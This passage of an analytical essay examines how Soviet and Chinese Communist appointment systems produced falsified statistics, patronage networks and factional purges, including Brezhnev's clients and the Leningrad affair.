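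Vetoes give officials a strong reason to hide bad news. In 2004 China's government began to set provinces yearly ceilings for accidental deaths, and officials who exceeded them risked their promotions. In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang (2017) found that the reported totals clustered just below the ceilings and dropped sharply just above them. Better safety could reduce deaths, but it would not make so many totals fall just under the limit, so some officials must have adjusted the figures.

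Under Laiwu's scorecard, the district's bureaus scored the townships, which was a partial safeguard. But those bureaus worked for the district's leaders, whom the city assessed in turn. Chinese researchers cited by Su and Tao found that many of the statistics used to assess leaders came from departments under those leaders, and that nobody checked them independently.

The score was also only part of the assessment. Colleagues and subordinates graded leaders on virtue, ability, diligence, achievement and integrity, and the party committee above made the final judgment. The grades were rarely harsh. In Gansu province's 2021 assessment of 2,038 leading officials, only 1% were found unfit for their posts or for promotion.

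#### Does growth win promotion?

Many economists have argued that China grew quickly because officials competed for promotion by developing their regions. Persson and Zhuravskaya, for example, write that provincial party secretaries faced well-defined promotion criteria closely tied to economic performance. The best-known evidence comes from *Political Turnover and Economic Performance* (2005) by Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou, which studied provincial party secretaries and governors from 1979 to 1995. Those whose provinces grew faster were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts. Average growth over a leader's term mattered more than growth in any one year.

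In 2010, Ran Tao and colleagues corrected errors in the data and could no longer reproduce the result. Choi found in 2012 that growth helped party secretaries but not governors. When Choi and two co-authors added more years to the same data in 2021, the effect disappeared for secretaries too.

Su and Tao then studied all provincial party secretaries and governors from 1978 to 2020. They compared each leader with himself at different times, to remove the influence of lasting qualities such as intelligence or charm. They found no sign that growth improved a leader's chances of promotion, though having worked with a top leader did. Tao is not a neutral judge of this dispute, because he also led the study that failed to replicate Li and Zhou's result. And if Beijing promoted leaders because fast growth revealed lasting ability, this method would miss much of the effect. Su and Tao acknowledge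 that models with and without this adjustment test somewhat different versions of the theory.

Pierre Landry, Xiaobo Lü and Haiyan Duan offered a way to reconcile some of these findings in *Does Performance Matter?* (2018). They compared provinces, cities and counties in 1999–2007 and found that economic performance counted for more in promotions at lower levels. Good performance helped both party secretaries and government heads in the counties, but it was negatively related to promotion for provincial party secretaries. They attribute this to a trade-off between loyalty and competence, since a capable provincial leader might threaten Beijing in a way that a capable county leader does not. Su and Tao's results do not contradict this, because they cover only provincial leaders.

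The growth figures in the county studies come from local governments, so promotion may have gone to officials who were better at inflating them. Economic growth probably did help some local officials to rise, but the evidence that it decided careers at the top is poor. According to Su and Tao, the assessments were designed more to punish poor performers than to find good ones, so even an official who expected no promotion had reason to exaggerate.

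### What the party tried

One remedy was to send inspectors from outside the local chain of command. An official then had to win over both the local and the outside inspectors, and each group might fear that the other would talk. This is why Mekhlis could tell Stalin about the bonuses and the KGB could arrest a police chief in Bukhara. But outside inspectors depended on the leaders who sent them. In 1948 Mekhlis's ministry investigated Azerbaijan, and the republic's party leader, Mir Jafar Bagirov, complained to Stalin about the inspectors. The Politburo took Bagirov's side and cut the ministry's powers.

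China's local discipline commissions, which investigate misconduct by party members, long answered to the local party committees they were supposed to watch. In 2013 the party gave higher-level commissions more say over who led the local ones and required local commissions to report cases upward. It also began to choose the head of each central inspection team for one round at a time, to give inspectors and officials less time to become friends. These changes made collusion harder but did not make the top leaders accountable.

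Soviet leaders also tried bans and punishments. The Politburo forbade managers to pay bonuses to party officials, and it briefly tried to take the central party staff out of economic management for the same purpose. In 1961, after Aleksei Larionov, the party leader in Ryazan, had won national fame with fraudulent meat deliveries, the Soviet Union made false reporting of plan results a crime punishable by up to three years in prison. The Uzbek fraud flourished despite this law because the threat of prison did little to deter officials who thought the police were on their side.

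Rotation has had mixed results. A newcomer has no family circle to protect and can blame his predecessor for bad figures. In 2017 the governor of Liaoning, who had taken office in 2015, admitted that local governments in the province had inflated their revenue between 2011 and 2014. Moving someone can also make it easier to investigate the place he left. Leutert cites Chang Xiaobing, whom the party transferred between state telecoms companies before he came under investigation. But a newcomer depends on local staff to explain the figures, and an official who expects to move in three years can leave the consequences of a false report to someone else.

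Audits work best when the auditors have information that the official cannot control. China's national statistics bureau began calculating provincial output itself, starting with the figures for 2019. This made it harder for governors to misreport growth, although the bureau still uses data collected in the provinces. Researchers have also estimated farm productivity from satellite images, which local officials cannot edit. Automated monitoring could extend these checks, but satellite images cannot show whether an official has taken a bribe.

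All these remedies depended on officials believing that the centre would punish them. In *Stealing the State* (1998), the political scientist Steven Solnick argued that this belief broke down under Gorbachev and that Soviet institutions then collapsed in something like a bank run. When an official saw colleagues take state assets without punishment, he had reason to take his own share before nothing was left. Solnick's clearest example is the Komsomol youth league, whose officials used new rules on youth enterprises to turn its money and property into private businesses in the late 1980s. He thought China had avoided such a run because its leaders gave local governments clearer rights to revenue and could still discipline officials who went too far. His account fits the Komsomol better than another of his cases, military conscription, where young men stopped turning up and officials had few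 assets to seize.

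## How appointment power produced patronage networks

A regional official who falsified his figures had less to fear if someone powerful in Moscow wanted him to stay. Rashidov in Uzbekistan and Brezhnev in Moscow belonged to the same patronage network, a chain of officials in which senior members (patrons) promote and protect junior ones (clients) in return for support. Oberender (2008), in *Die Partei der Patrone und Klienten*, a study of Brezhnev's personal rule, points out that patron and client never write down what they owe each other and cannot enforce it. Either may drop the other for a better arrangement. Many patrons have patrons of their own, and this links pairs of officials into networks.

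The party designed its appointment lists to make every official depend on the centre. But the centre managed too many people to know them all, so it relied on what their superiors said about them. Each lower committee also had its own list of posts to fill. According to Oberender, Soviet officials had no right to promotion, and no formal rules governed it. With no other institution to turn to, an ambitious official therefore had to please one particular boss, even though his post officially came from the party. Lewin reports that speakers at the December 1926 meeting about the appointments office were already warning of a new privileged caste, and said the party had no safeguard against "hangers-on".

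Bosses wanted a following because they needed deputies who could help them meet unrealistic targets by finding scarce materials through half-legal means and keeping quiet about it. Strangers might report them, so newly promoted officials often brought in old colleagues instead of relying on existing staff.

Oberender also gives a cultural explanation. He thinks men from peasant and workers' families saw authority in persons more than in institutions. Of the 23 full and candidate members of the Politburo at the start of 1975, 11 came from peasant families and 8 from workers' families. His explanation is hard to test, because these men also made their careers under Stalin and would have learned the same view of authority there. His comparison with other countries suggests that the appointment system left room for patronage to vary a good deal. In Romania, Nicolae and Elena Ceaușescu filled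 leading posts with relatives and people from their home region, but he knows of nothing so extreme in East Germany, Poland, Czechoslovakia or Hungary, which also had Communist personnel systems.

### How a following grows

Suppose the party sends a new first secretary to a region where he knows nobody. He brings in one former deputy to run the largest city and another to head the regional cadre department. They help choose the delegates who will re-elect him at the next party conference. When a factory is about to miss its plan, they tell him before Moscow finds out, and they deal with the inspectors. The region's results look good, and the Central Committee promotes him to a job in the capital. He takes some of his people with him and leaves the others in charge of the region, with a friend at the centre. Each of them has also filled the posts below him in the same way.

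Stalin complained to the Central Committee in March 1937 about leaders who brought their own people with them to new posts. Levon Mirzoyan, the party leader in Kazakhstan, had brought 30 or 40 of "his own" people from Azerbaijan and the Urals, where he had worked before. Stalin said that a leader who did this wanted some independence from both the local people and the Central Committee. He was probably right, though he had been promoting his own old comrades from the Caucasus for years.

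Clients could abandon a patron in trouble, so he needed some reason to expect their help. *Are Factions Self-Enforcing Contracts* (2016), a study of Chinese officials, argues that a following is worth having only if the patron knows that his clients will very probably suffer when he falls. An invented example shows why. A client's post is worth 100 to him. Working hard for his patron during a crisis leaves him worse off by 5 but raises the patron's chance of surviving it by 10 percentage points.

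- If the client has a 90% chance of keeping his post under a new boss, his effort is worth 1 to him (0.10 × 100 × 0.10), so he does nothing.
- If he has only a 30% chance, his effort is worth 7 (0.10 × 100 × 0.70), so he helps.

On this reasoning, a patron can rely most on people whom no other boss would keep. An able engineer with several possible protectors is a less dependable client than a mediocre one with only one. This gives a district secretary, as much as a dictator, another reason to choose loyalty over competence.

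### The circular flow of power

The historian Robert Daniels described what happens when the patron is the head of the party. In an essay of 1971 he called it a "circular flow of power". It worked in four steps:

1. The General Secretary and his staff chose the party secretaries of the regions and republics.
2. Those secretaries managed the local conferences that elected delegates to the party congress.
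3. The congress elected the Central Committee, and many of the seats went to the same secretaries.
4. The Central Committee confirmed the Politburo and the General Secretary in office.

The party appeared to elect its leader from below at every step, but he had chosen many of the voters. In *The Secretariat and the Local Organizations in the Russian Communist Party, 1921-1923*, Daniels argued that the party became truly monolithic in the years just after the civil war, when the Secretariat began placing local secretaries in large numbers.

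The party congress of December 1925 gives some support to this account. Grigory Zinoviev, who ran the Leningrad party organization, opposed the leadership at the congress. The delegates backed the leadership by 559 votes to 65, and nearly all the votes against came from Leningrad, the one big city where an opponent of Stalin controlled the local party machine. It is unlikely that only Leningrad's delegates had serious doubts, so many delegates probably voted with whoever controlled their local party organization.

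But controlling someone's vote does not guarantee their loyalty. In *Stalin as General Secretary* (2005), the historian James Harris writes that nearly every biography of Stalin mentions his power over appointments, but few scholars had studied it closely. From the late 1970s, some historians doubted that the secretaries were personally loyal to Stalin or would carry out his wishes without question, and Harris reports that evidence from the Soviet archives has since strengthened those doubts. Stalin's staff also placed so many people that most of them can't have had a personal tie to him.

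The circular flow can work without such ties. In the usual account, the secretaries voted for Stalin in return for security in their posts, and a secretary could accept that bargain without liking him. The bargain also explains how the Central Committee could later turn against a leader who had promoted many of its members, since their support depended on keeping what he had given them. Khrushchev's party rules of 1961 required regular turnover on party committees. In 1962 he split most regional committees into separate ones for industry and agriculture, which left many secretaries with only half of their old organization. The Central Committee removed him in 1964. His successors quickly reunited the regional committees, and in 1966 they dropped the turnover rules.

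### Family circles in the regions

Regions had larger versions of the factory "family circles" that former Soviet managers described to Berliner. A regional circle might include the first secretary, the police chief, the prosecutor, the newspaper editor and the directors of the biggest plants. The party had set up control commissions to check on local committees, but local organizations elected the commissions' members, so the committees in effect chose their own inspectors. By the late 1920s, the commissions mostly did what the committees told them.

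In *Substate dictatorship*, Gorlizki and Khlevniuk (2020) treat the first secretaries of Soviet regions and republics as small-scale dictators who had fewer ways to hold on to power than Stalin did. A regional leader could not, for example, simply order the secret police to shoot a rival. Like other dictators, he faced threats from his colleagues and from the population, but the Central Committee could also dismiss him.

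The leader had three main ways to control the people around him, according to Kokosalakis's (2023) review of the book. He could promote a man so far above his abilities or seniority that the man could not expect to keep the post under anybody else. He could collect compromising material for blackmail, which was easy because almost every manager had broken some rule to meet the plan. He could also push people out of political life. Expulsion from the party was a catastrophe for some committed members and drove a few to suicide.

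Gorlizki and Khlevniuk sort the regional leaders into three types by how they combined these methods and how well they held off competitors. Substate dictators ruled their regions almost unchecked, in a military style. Contested autocrats tried to do the same but met more resistance, for example from the director of a giant factory who had his own backers in Moscow. Both types appeared in Stalin's last years. The third type, the party governor, had become the norm by the Brezhnev period. He was still plainly in charge, but he respected seniority and treated other officials with more courtesy.

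When Moscow's reforms created a new body or procedure in the regions, the first secretary could often staff it with his own people and use it for his own purposes. This helps explain why the many special departments and envoys that Lewin describes did so little to break up local circles.

Kokosalakis praises the archival work but thinks the book has too little on the planned economy. The criticism is fair, because the plan gave local officials much of their reason to protect one another. He also doubts the book's suggestion that Marxism was just a common language for the elite, because that would make it hard to explain why the party kept trying to expel careerists, or why expulsion hurt some members so badly.

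### Brezhnev's friends from Dnepropetrovsk

Brezhnev came to power in October 1964 as first among equals. He had studied and then worked as an official in the industrial region around Dnepropetrovsk, in Soviet Ukraine, and had later run the party in Moldavia. In his first decade or so in power, he moved so many old friends from both places into senior posts that Muscovites spoke of a "Dnepropetrovsk mafia". Oberender counts five who had studied with him at the same metallurgical institute.

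| Field | Client | Post under Brezhnev |
|---|---|---|
| Party leadership | Andrei Kirilenko | Central Committee secretary |
| Party staff | Konstantin Chernenko | Head of the Central Committee's General Department |
| Leader's office | Georgy Tsukanov | Head of Brezhnev's personal office |
| Republics | Vladimir Shcherbitsky | Party leader of Ukraine from 1972 |
| Government | Nikolai Tikhonov | Deputy premier from 1965, premier from 1980 |
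| Construction | Ignaty Novikov | Deputy premier |
| Ordinary police | Nikolai Shchelokov | Interior minister |
| Secret police | Georgy Tsinev and Semyon Tsvigun | Deputy heads of the KGB |
| Army | Konstantin Grushevoi | Head of the Moscow Military District's political administration |
| Science and education | Sergei Trapeznikov | Head of the Central Committee department |

Because the party staffed every field through one system, its leader could put friends in all of them. These friends were useful to Brezhnev mainly where he did not trust the person in charge. He disliked the premier, Aleksei Kosygin, and by Oberender's account installed five of his own associates as deputy premiers to counterbalance him. When Kosygin resigned in 1980, one of the five, the 75-year-old Tikhonov, took his place. Brezhnev got on well with Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, but according to Oberender it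 was an open secret that Tsinev and Tsvigun were there to watch Andropov.

Some appointments were good. Dmitry Ustinov, the defence minister and a close friend of Brezhnev's, had a reputation for competence, although he had risen long before Brezhnev could have helped him. Others were embarrassing. Trapeznikov made so many mistakes in his speeches that listeners compiled lists of them. When people complained to Novikov about construction, he liked to ask whether they knew he had studied with Brezhnev. Brezhnev's pilot became minister of civil aviation, and Brezhnev's son-in-law, Yuri Churbanov, went from a minor police job to deputy interior minister in nine years.

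Patronage networks are harder to measure than to illustrate with colourful cases. In *Patronage and Politics in the USSR*, Willerton (1991) tried to measure them using the careers of more than 2,000 officials, including national leaders and regional officials in Azerbaijan and Lithuania. He looked for people who had worked together and then risen together. In *Patronage Networks and Coalition Building in the Brezhnev Era*, he counted officials as Brezhnev's protégés only if they had served with Brezhnev and moved up under him before he took power in 1964.

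The cut-off date makes the test stricter, because if everyone who rose after 1964 counted as a client, Brezhnev's clients would by definition have done well after 1964. But the rule leaves out people who attached themselves to him later, such as Andropov. It also leaves out Eduard Shevardnadze and Heydar Aliyev, whom Brezhnev's leadership appointed as party chiefs in Georgia and Azerbaijan and who then praised him extravagantly. The rule may also include a few men who just happened to work in the same region. Willerton concludes that the network gave Brezhnev a base in more institutions than his formal powers as General Secretary would have.

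#### What clients gave and got

Clients had to keep proving their loyalty. Ambitious regional secretaries holidayed where Brezhnev did. People said that the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, pretended to enjoy hunting because Brezhnev loved it. Rashidov sent letters of devotion and a portrait of Brezhnev embroidered in gold thread, and addressed him in 1982 as a "dearly beloved father". In return he received four Orders of Lenin in Brezhnev's last six years, on top of the six he already had. Medals were a fairly reliable sign of favour, and an official who went a long time without one had reason to worry.

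The leaders of the republics also courted whoever handled appointments. After Yegor Ligachev took over the Central Committee department that dealt with cadres in 1983, the Ukrainian party leadership sent him a crate of presents, which he sent back. He later learned that the Ukrainian Central Committee kept a warehouse of crystal, electrical goods and furniture for such occasions.

A client who stayed in favour was very hard to remove. Andropov repeatedly gave Brezhnev evidence against Shchelokov, who lived in the same apartment building as both of them, but Brezhnev did not act on it. Mikhail Gorbachev, then party secretary in Stavropol, kept warning Moscow about corruption in neighbouring Krasnodar. Its party secretary, Sergei Medunov, had served in the same regiment as Brezhnev during the war and kept his post for nine years.

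Yet Brezhnev could also give a client up. Vasily Mzhavanadze had run Georgia's party for almost twenty years and had won the Caucasus leaders over to Brezhnev's side in the plot against Khrushchev. In 1972 Shevardnadze, then Georgia's interior minister, brought Moscow evidence of corruption that he had secretly collected for years. Brezhnev hesitated long before letting Mzhavanadze retire, and nobody prosecuted him. Oberender thinks the contrast between these cases kept everyone nervous, because officials had no rule for predicting when they would lose protection.

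Brezhnev's clients all lost their protector when he died in November 1982. Shchelokov lost his ministry within weeks and shot himself in 1984. Andropov had already had Medunov moved out of Krasnodar, and Medunov lost his seat on the Central Committee in 1983. Churbanov later went to prison. But a client with enough standing of his own could survive. Shcherbitsky ran Ukraine until 1989, and Chernenko led the Soviet Union for a year after Andropov's death.

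### Ties and promotion in China

Researchers on China have much more data, because the party publishes its officials' biographies. It does not publish who their patrons are, so researchers infer ties from shared hometowns, schools or workplaces, or from who was in charge when an official was promoted. Their findings differ on whether ties help officials' careers.

Shih, Adolph and Liu (2012), in *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party*, studied the rank of Central Committee members at the congresses held since China's economic reforms began. The party lists only alternate members in order of votes received, so the study used a statistical method that can work with a partly known ranking. Ties to top leaders helped officials gain higher rank, as did education and the amount of revenue their provinces collected. The researchers found no evidence that fast economic growth in an official's province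 helped at any of these congresses.

In *Political Selection in China* (2015), Ruixue Jia, Masayuki Kudamatsu and David Seim studied provincial party secretaries and governors between 1993 and 2009. They counted a provincial leader as connected if he had worked with someone who was now on the Politburo's Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the party. They found that good growth figures improved a leader's chances of promotion more if he had a connection. This effect was stronger when he was much younger than his patron. They suggest that connections make junior officials loyal, so top leaders can promote able ones without fearing them. If so, patronage eases the problem in Egorov and Sonin's story of the vizier. Su and Tao found no effect of growth among provincial leaders as a whole, but an average could hide an effect limited to those with connections.

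In *Making Bureaucracy Work* (2018), Junyan Jiang asked whether clients govern better. He followed Chinese cities from 2000 to 2011 and used city leaders' past promotions to identify their patrons. Cities whose leaders had a tie to the provincial leader then in office grew significantly faster than others. Jiang argues that the tie eases the principal-agent problem because the provincial leader can credibly promise to reward a client. These cities might also have grown faster because provincial leaders had promoted abler officials in the first place or steered money to their friends, and Jiang ran further tests against several such explanations. But a patron may also be slow to question a client's growth figures.

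Fisman, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2020) found in *Social Ties and the Selection of China's Political Elite* that sharing either a hometown or a college with a sitting Politburo member surprisingly lowered a candidate's chance of joining the Politburo, by between 5.6 and 9.5 percentage points.

#### Why the studies disagree

Part of the answer is that Fisman and colleagues compared candidates from the same city or college, who differed in whether a sitting Politburo member shared that background. The invented numbers below show how much this choice of comparison can matter. College A produces strong candidates and usually has a graduate in the Politburo, while College B rarely has one.

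| College | Candidates with a fellow graduate in the Politburo | Candidates without one |
|---|---|---|
| A | 18 of 90 chosen (20%) | 3 of 10 chosen (30%) |
| B | 0 of 10 chosen (0%) | 9 of 90 chosen (10%) |
| Both together | 18 of 100 chosen (18%) | 12 of 100 chosen (12%) |

When candidates from all colleges are pooled, those with connections seem to have a 6-point advantage, but within each college they are at a 10-point disadvantage. A study that ignores college quality would therefore attribute to connections an advantage that comes from the college's reputation.

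The kind of tie also matters. Two people from the same city may never have met, whereas a former boss knows how a subordinate behaves under pressure and may have helped him before. Fisman and colleagues say their results differ from earlier ones partly because they looked at hometowns and colleges rather than shared workplaces. *Factions of Different Stripes* compared four ways of measuring ties and found that, among Chinese leaders, Hu Jintao recruited mainly people he had worked with, while Hu Yaobang, Jiang Zemin and Xi Jinping drew on a wider range of connections. A study that uses only one definition of a tie could therefore miss some leaders' clients. The same paper also found that a general secretary had more influence over promotions to full Central Committee membership in his first term than later.

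A patron's interests change with the level of the post. A provincial secretary who promotes a client to run a city gets a helper who cannot easily replace him, but a Politburo member who brings in someone from his own group may get a competitor for the same few seats. Fisman and colleagues found that the penalty for a connection was much stronger when it was to a junior Politburo member, which fits this explanation. The penalty was just as strong when the member was about to retire and free a seat, so an informal limit on seats for each city or college is unlikely to be the cause.

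Taken at face value, the studies suggest that having worked for the right person helps a Chinese official win promotion up to the provincial level and probably onto the Central Committee, and that a shared hometown is a poor substitute at the top. Their agreement on the first point is weaker evidence than it looks because some of the studies use the same data. SCCEI's *Experience vs. Connections*, a brief from a Stanford research centre, describes a study of 1,598 Central Committee members between 1982 and 2017 that took their career histories mainly from the database of Shih and colleagues.

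### Did networks help the system or weaken it?

Oberender argues that patronage had uses as well as faults. In the 1920s the Soviet state had weak offices and bad communications, and personal ties helped it extend its control over the country. These ties later connected ministries with regions and Moscow with the republics. A regional secretary who needed pipes could telephone an old colleague in the right ministry, which was often quicker than asking the planners.

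Networks could also help leaders agree on policy. *Patronage and the Brezhnev policy program* (1991), a chapter of Willerton's book, argues that patronage bridged officials' differing interests in a party that did not admit to basic disagreements. Clients were under pressure to support their patron's programme as well as his career. Willerton checked this against officials' public speeches and found a complex relationship between patronage and support for policy. Speeches are weak evidence, since an official could praise a policy in Moscow and ignore it at home.

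The Uzbek cotton fraud shows the damage more clearly. Brezhnev valued Rashidov, the Uzbek party leader, for pushing cotton-growing against local opposition. Rashidov placed 14 relatives on the staff of the republic's Central Committee alone. Uzbeks kept complaining to Moscow about him, but this had no effect while Brezhnev lived.

The growth in Jiang's cities and Rashidov's cotton figures may be less contradictory than they seem, because in both cases clients delivered what their patrons rewarded. Brezhnev rewarded cotton figures, and Rashidov supplied them. A patron who wants growth and can check the figures may get real growth from a loyal client.

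A network could also keep a patron in office when he was no longer fit for it. Brezhnev became very ill in the mid-1970s and, according to his long-time assistant Andrei Aleksandrov-Agentov, twice seriously considered resigning. The men around him, who feared for their own posts, told him that he was irreplaceable and that a statesman's best years began at 70, and he stayed in office until he died at 75.

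## Factions at the top and the purges used against them

The men who talked Brezhnev out of resigning had good reason to worry, because nobody knew who would succeed him or which officials the successor would keep in their posts. The Soviet party had no rule for choosing its next leader. The general secretary had no fixed term and no deputy who would automatically take over, so he stayed until he died or his colleagues removed him.

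A patronage network becomes a faction when it competes for the top posts, alone or with allied networks. Lower down, networks can often leave each other alone, because there are thousands of posts and an official who misses one may get another. There are far fewer near the top. China's Central Committee has about 205 full members, the Politburo about 25 and its Standing Committee seven, and only one person can be general secretary. The loser may go to prison, and his clients may be purged too, so each group has a reason to act against its rivals first.

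After the party banned factions in 1921, they continued to compete, but no longer openly. A faction could not publish a programme or count its supporters, but it could still put friends into vacant posts and collect evidence against its rivals. If it won, it could accuse the losers of factionalism.

After Mao, China's leaders adopted informal rules for sharing power, which the political scientist Andrew Nathan credits to Deng Xiaoping. Senior leaders served no more than two terms, and the top leader consulted his colleagues and retired elders. The rules helped China through the successions of 2002 and 2012, but no court or other body could enforce them against a leader who wanted to stay. China's legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency in 2018, and Xi Jinping took a third term as party leader in 2022.

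### Can one faction destroy another?

Nathan argued in *A Factionalism Model for CCP Politics* (1973) that Chinese factions could not eliminate each other. He saw a faction as a chain of personal ties that ran through its leader. Such a chain cannot grow very large or coordinate its members well, so no faction stays much stronger than the rest for long. When one gets ahead, the others combine against it. Since an enemy may later become an ally, leaders observe a "code of civility" and seldom kill or jail their opponents. Nathan thought this also made it hard for them to agree on any bold policy.

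The political scientist Tang Tsou replied in 1976 that factions in a Communist party work inside a formal hierarchy, and that a group that captures the hierarchy can use it to defeat everyone else. Events in Beijing that year supported him. Mao died on 9 September, and within a month his successor, Hua Guofeng, ordered the arrest of the four leading radicals, the "Gang of Four", who never returned to politics.

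Soviet history has examples of both outcomes. In June 1957 most members of the Presidium, as the Politburo was then called, voted to remove Khrushchev. He insisted that only the Central Committee could do so, and Marshal Zhukov helped fly its members to Moscow, where they backed Khrushchev. Among his opponents, Molotov became ambassador to Mongolia and Georgy Malenkov went to run a power station in Kazakhstan. Khrushchev followed Nathan's code of civility but still destroyed the faction.

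Nathan's model works best when rival leaders each control some of the appointments, police and troops. That balance is fragile when power is fused, because a leader who gains control of all three can remove his opponents one by one.

### Measuring factions in China

In *Factions in Nondemocracies*, Francois, Trebbi and Xiao (2023) built an economic model of how factions compete and tested it on the careers of China's leaders. The figures below come from an earlier version, Francois and colleagues' 2020 working paper.

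The study identified factions by career. Officials who had held provincial or national posts in the Communist Youth League, Hu Jintao's power base, counted as one faction, and those who had held posts in Shanghai, Jiang Zemin's base, counted as another. The study also tracked military men and "princelings", the children of prominent party families, to see whether they acted as factions too. These definitions are clear but crude. For example, Xi counts as both a princeling and a member of the Shanghai group.

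In the model, officials support a candidate for a vacant post because they want someone who will govern well and because they want their own faction to gain. How much the second reason matters depends on the faction's cohesion, θ, which runs from 0, when members do not care about each other's gains, to 1, when they value them as much as their own. Senior officials' support carries more weight, and luck also affects who gets the post.

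Most Chinese institutions have a pair of top leaders, such as a provincial party secretary and a governor. The model assumes that both profit personally from providing public services, and that each extra unit of service brings less profit. Two leaders from the same faction therefore hold back services to keep their profits up, much as two companies in a cartel restrict output. If v measures the profit from the first unit, the services they provide are:

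- Leaders from different factions: 2v ÷ 3
- Leaders from the same faction: 2v ÷ (3 + θ)

With θ at 0.82, the study's estimate for the Youth League, two leaders from the same faction provide about 21% less, so everyone outside the faction has a reason to stop it from taking both posts.

The model predicts that faction members will rise faster than other officials but will seldom hold both posts in a pair. The data on Central Committee members after Mao fit both predictions. Members of the two factions had promotion rates about 10 percentage points higher than unaffiliated officials, and they did better still when their own people were in power:

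| Estimate | Youth League | Shanghai group |
|---|---|---|
| Added advantage when the top leader belongs to the faction | 28.6 points | 10.8 points |
| Added advantage for each extra 10% of Standing Committee seats | 5.2 points | 6.3 points |
| Cohesion (θ) | 0.82 | 0.85 |

Between 1992 and 2014, Youth League officials held both posts in 2.2% of the leading pairs, about half the 4.1% expected from random matching. The princelings' cohesion was statistically indistinguishable from zero, which fits the rivalry between Xi Jinping and Bo Xilai, both princelings.

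These patterns support the model less than they appear to, because Francois and colleagues chose its parameters partly to reproduce them. The 2017 party congress was a better test because they had not used it in the estimation. By their own calculation, their forecast of each group's share at each level of the leadership was off by about 2.6 percentage points on average. That error is not small, since three of the four groups usually held only 5 to 10% of Central Committee seats, though Francois and colleagues call the forecast remarkably close.

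The model also estimates that the top leader had 16.5% of the influence over promotions and each other member of the Standing Committee had 8%, which is far from one-man rule. The estimate covers the period before Xi consolidated power. In 2022 he filled the Standing Committee with his own associates, and Hu Chunhua, the best-known younger politician from the Youth League, lost his seat on the Politburo. In a simulation where only the leader's support counted, China's output fell by about 11%. Roughly nine tenths of the loss came from allies sharing power unchecked, and the rest from promoting less able people. The size of the loss depends heavily on the model's assumptions.

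### The Leningrad affair

Aleksei Kuznetsov, who rebuilt the Soviet appointment lists after the war, belonged to a faction. He had risen quickly in Leningrad in 1937, when Stalin's purge emptied the posts above him, and he helped run the city during the German siege. His patron was Andrei Zhdanov, the former Leningrad party leader. By 1948 Nikolai Voznesensky, who had worked in Leningrad in the 1930s, ran the state planning agency. Mikhail Rodionov, who headed the government of the Russian republic, came from Gorky, where Zhdanov had led the party before he moved to Leningrad. Kuznetsov's control of cadre work had also helped men from Leningrad become party secretaries in regions such as Crimea and Yaroslavl.

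Zhdanov died in August 1948. Malenkov, his main rival, had just returned to the party's Secretariat, and Lavrenty Beria, the former secret police chief, was Malenkov's ally. The first accusations against the Leningrad group, early in 1949, were minor. The city had hosted a national trade fair, allegedly without proper permission from Moscow, and an anonymous letter writer alleged that officials had hidden the few ballots cast against the leadership at a local party conference.

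On 15 February the Politburo dismissed Kuznetsov, Rodionov and the Leningrad party leader, Pyotr Popkov. It accused them of setting up their own relationship with the city outside the Central Committee's control. Popkov had asked Voznesensky to act as Leningrad's "patron" in Moscow, and the Politburo treated this as evidence. Malenkov then went to Leningrad and got the local committee to denounce its own leaders. In March Voznesensky lost his post as head of the planning agency over charges that he had set industry's targets too low.

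Police arrested Kuznetsov in Malenkov's office that August. The Soviet Union, which had abolished the death penalty in 1947, restored it in January 1950 for traitors, spies and saboteurs. On 30 September a court in Leningrad sentenced Kuznetsov, Voznesensky, Rodionov, Popkov and two other city leaders to death, and executioners shot them within hours. A later Soviet review counted 214 people convicted in the wider affair, 145 of them relatives of the accused. About 2,000 officials in the Leningrad region lost their posts.

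The Soviet supreme court cleared the main defendants in 1954. No evidence has emerged of a plot against Stalin or of the alleged plan to found a separate Russian Communist party.

Khrushchev blamed the Leningrad Affair on Malenkov and Beria, which suited him because both had been his rivals. The two men gained from the affair and probably encouraged it, but only Stalin could have ordered the death of a Politburo member like Voznesensky. Benjamin Tromly's *The Leningrad Affair and Soviet Patronage Politics* (2004) explains the affair mainly through the patronage network. This explanation is more convincing, because Stalin had already complained in 1937 about leaders who took their own people with them from post to post. Yet he had let Kuznetsov's group grow for years, and Malenkov had a following too. Aleksei Kosygin, who was close to the Leningrad group and related to Kuznetsov by marriage,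 survived and later became premier. Officials could not have worked out from such cases how much patronage was safe.

### What a purge does

The Leningrad affair was small compared with the purges of 1936–38. Police records list about 680,000 death sentences for 1937 and 1938 alone. Most of the victims were ordinary people, including peasants and national minorities, but senior officials faced an unusually high risk. Khrushchev told the 1956 party congress that police had arrested and shot 98 of the 139 full and candidate members of the Central Committee elected in 1934.

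A purge breaks up a network by making its members' ties to each other dangerous. Interrogators asked each prisoner to name his associates, and having once worked together could become evidence of conspiracy. Dismissing only the patron would have left his clients in place to help each other or look for a new protector. But the vacancies left by a purge also made room for new networks. Kuznetsov owed his early rise to the deaths of older Leningrad officials, and by the late 1940s his own group was doing what Stalin had complained about a decade earlier.

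A purge also destroys knowledge. Lewin describes a "desperate and chaotic promotion" to replace people the police had taken away, including staff of the cadre departments. After the war, officials discussed the appointment system as if nobody had tried one before. They apparently did not examine how it had worked in the 1920s, although they carefully studied precedents, even tsarist ones, for other new institutions.

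The 1937 census found several million fewer people than Stalin had claimed, partly because of the famine of 1932–33. The government suppressed the results, and police arrested the statisticians in charge, some of whom were shot. A new team produced a more acceptable total in 1939. Soviet steel output tripled in the five years to 1937 but barely changed in the next three. The purge of managers and engineers was probably one cause, though shortages and the shift to arms production make its effect hard to measure.

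Officials who survive a purge may avoid decisions that somebody could later hold against them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that approving a new factory helps an official's career by 2 points and an investigation hurts it by 100. If the approval has a 1% chance of leading to an investigation, he expects to gain 1 point and signs. If a campaign raises the chance to 3%, he expects to lose 1 point and doesn't sign, even though the factory would be just as useful.

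China's anti-corruption campaign offers some evidence of this. A 2017 study by Nan Chen and Zemin Zhong, cited by Francois and colleagues, found that fewer new businesses opened in places that provincial discipline inspectors had visited. Frightened officials may have stopped issuing permits, but some firms may also have depended on bribes that the inspections made too risky.

### Surrounding oneself with weak colleagues

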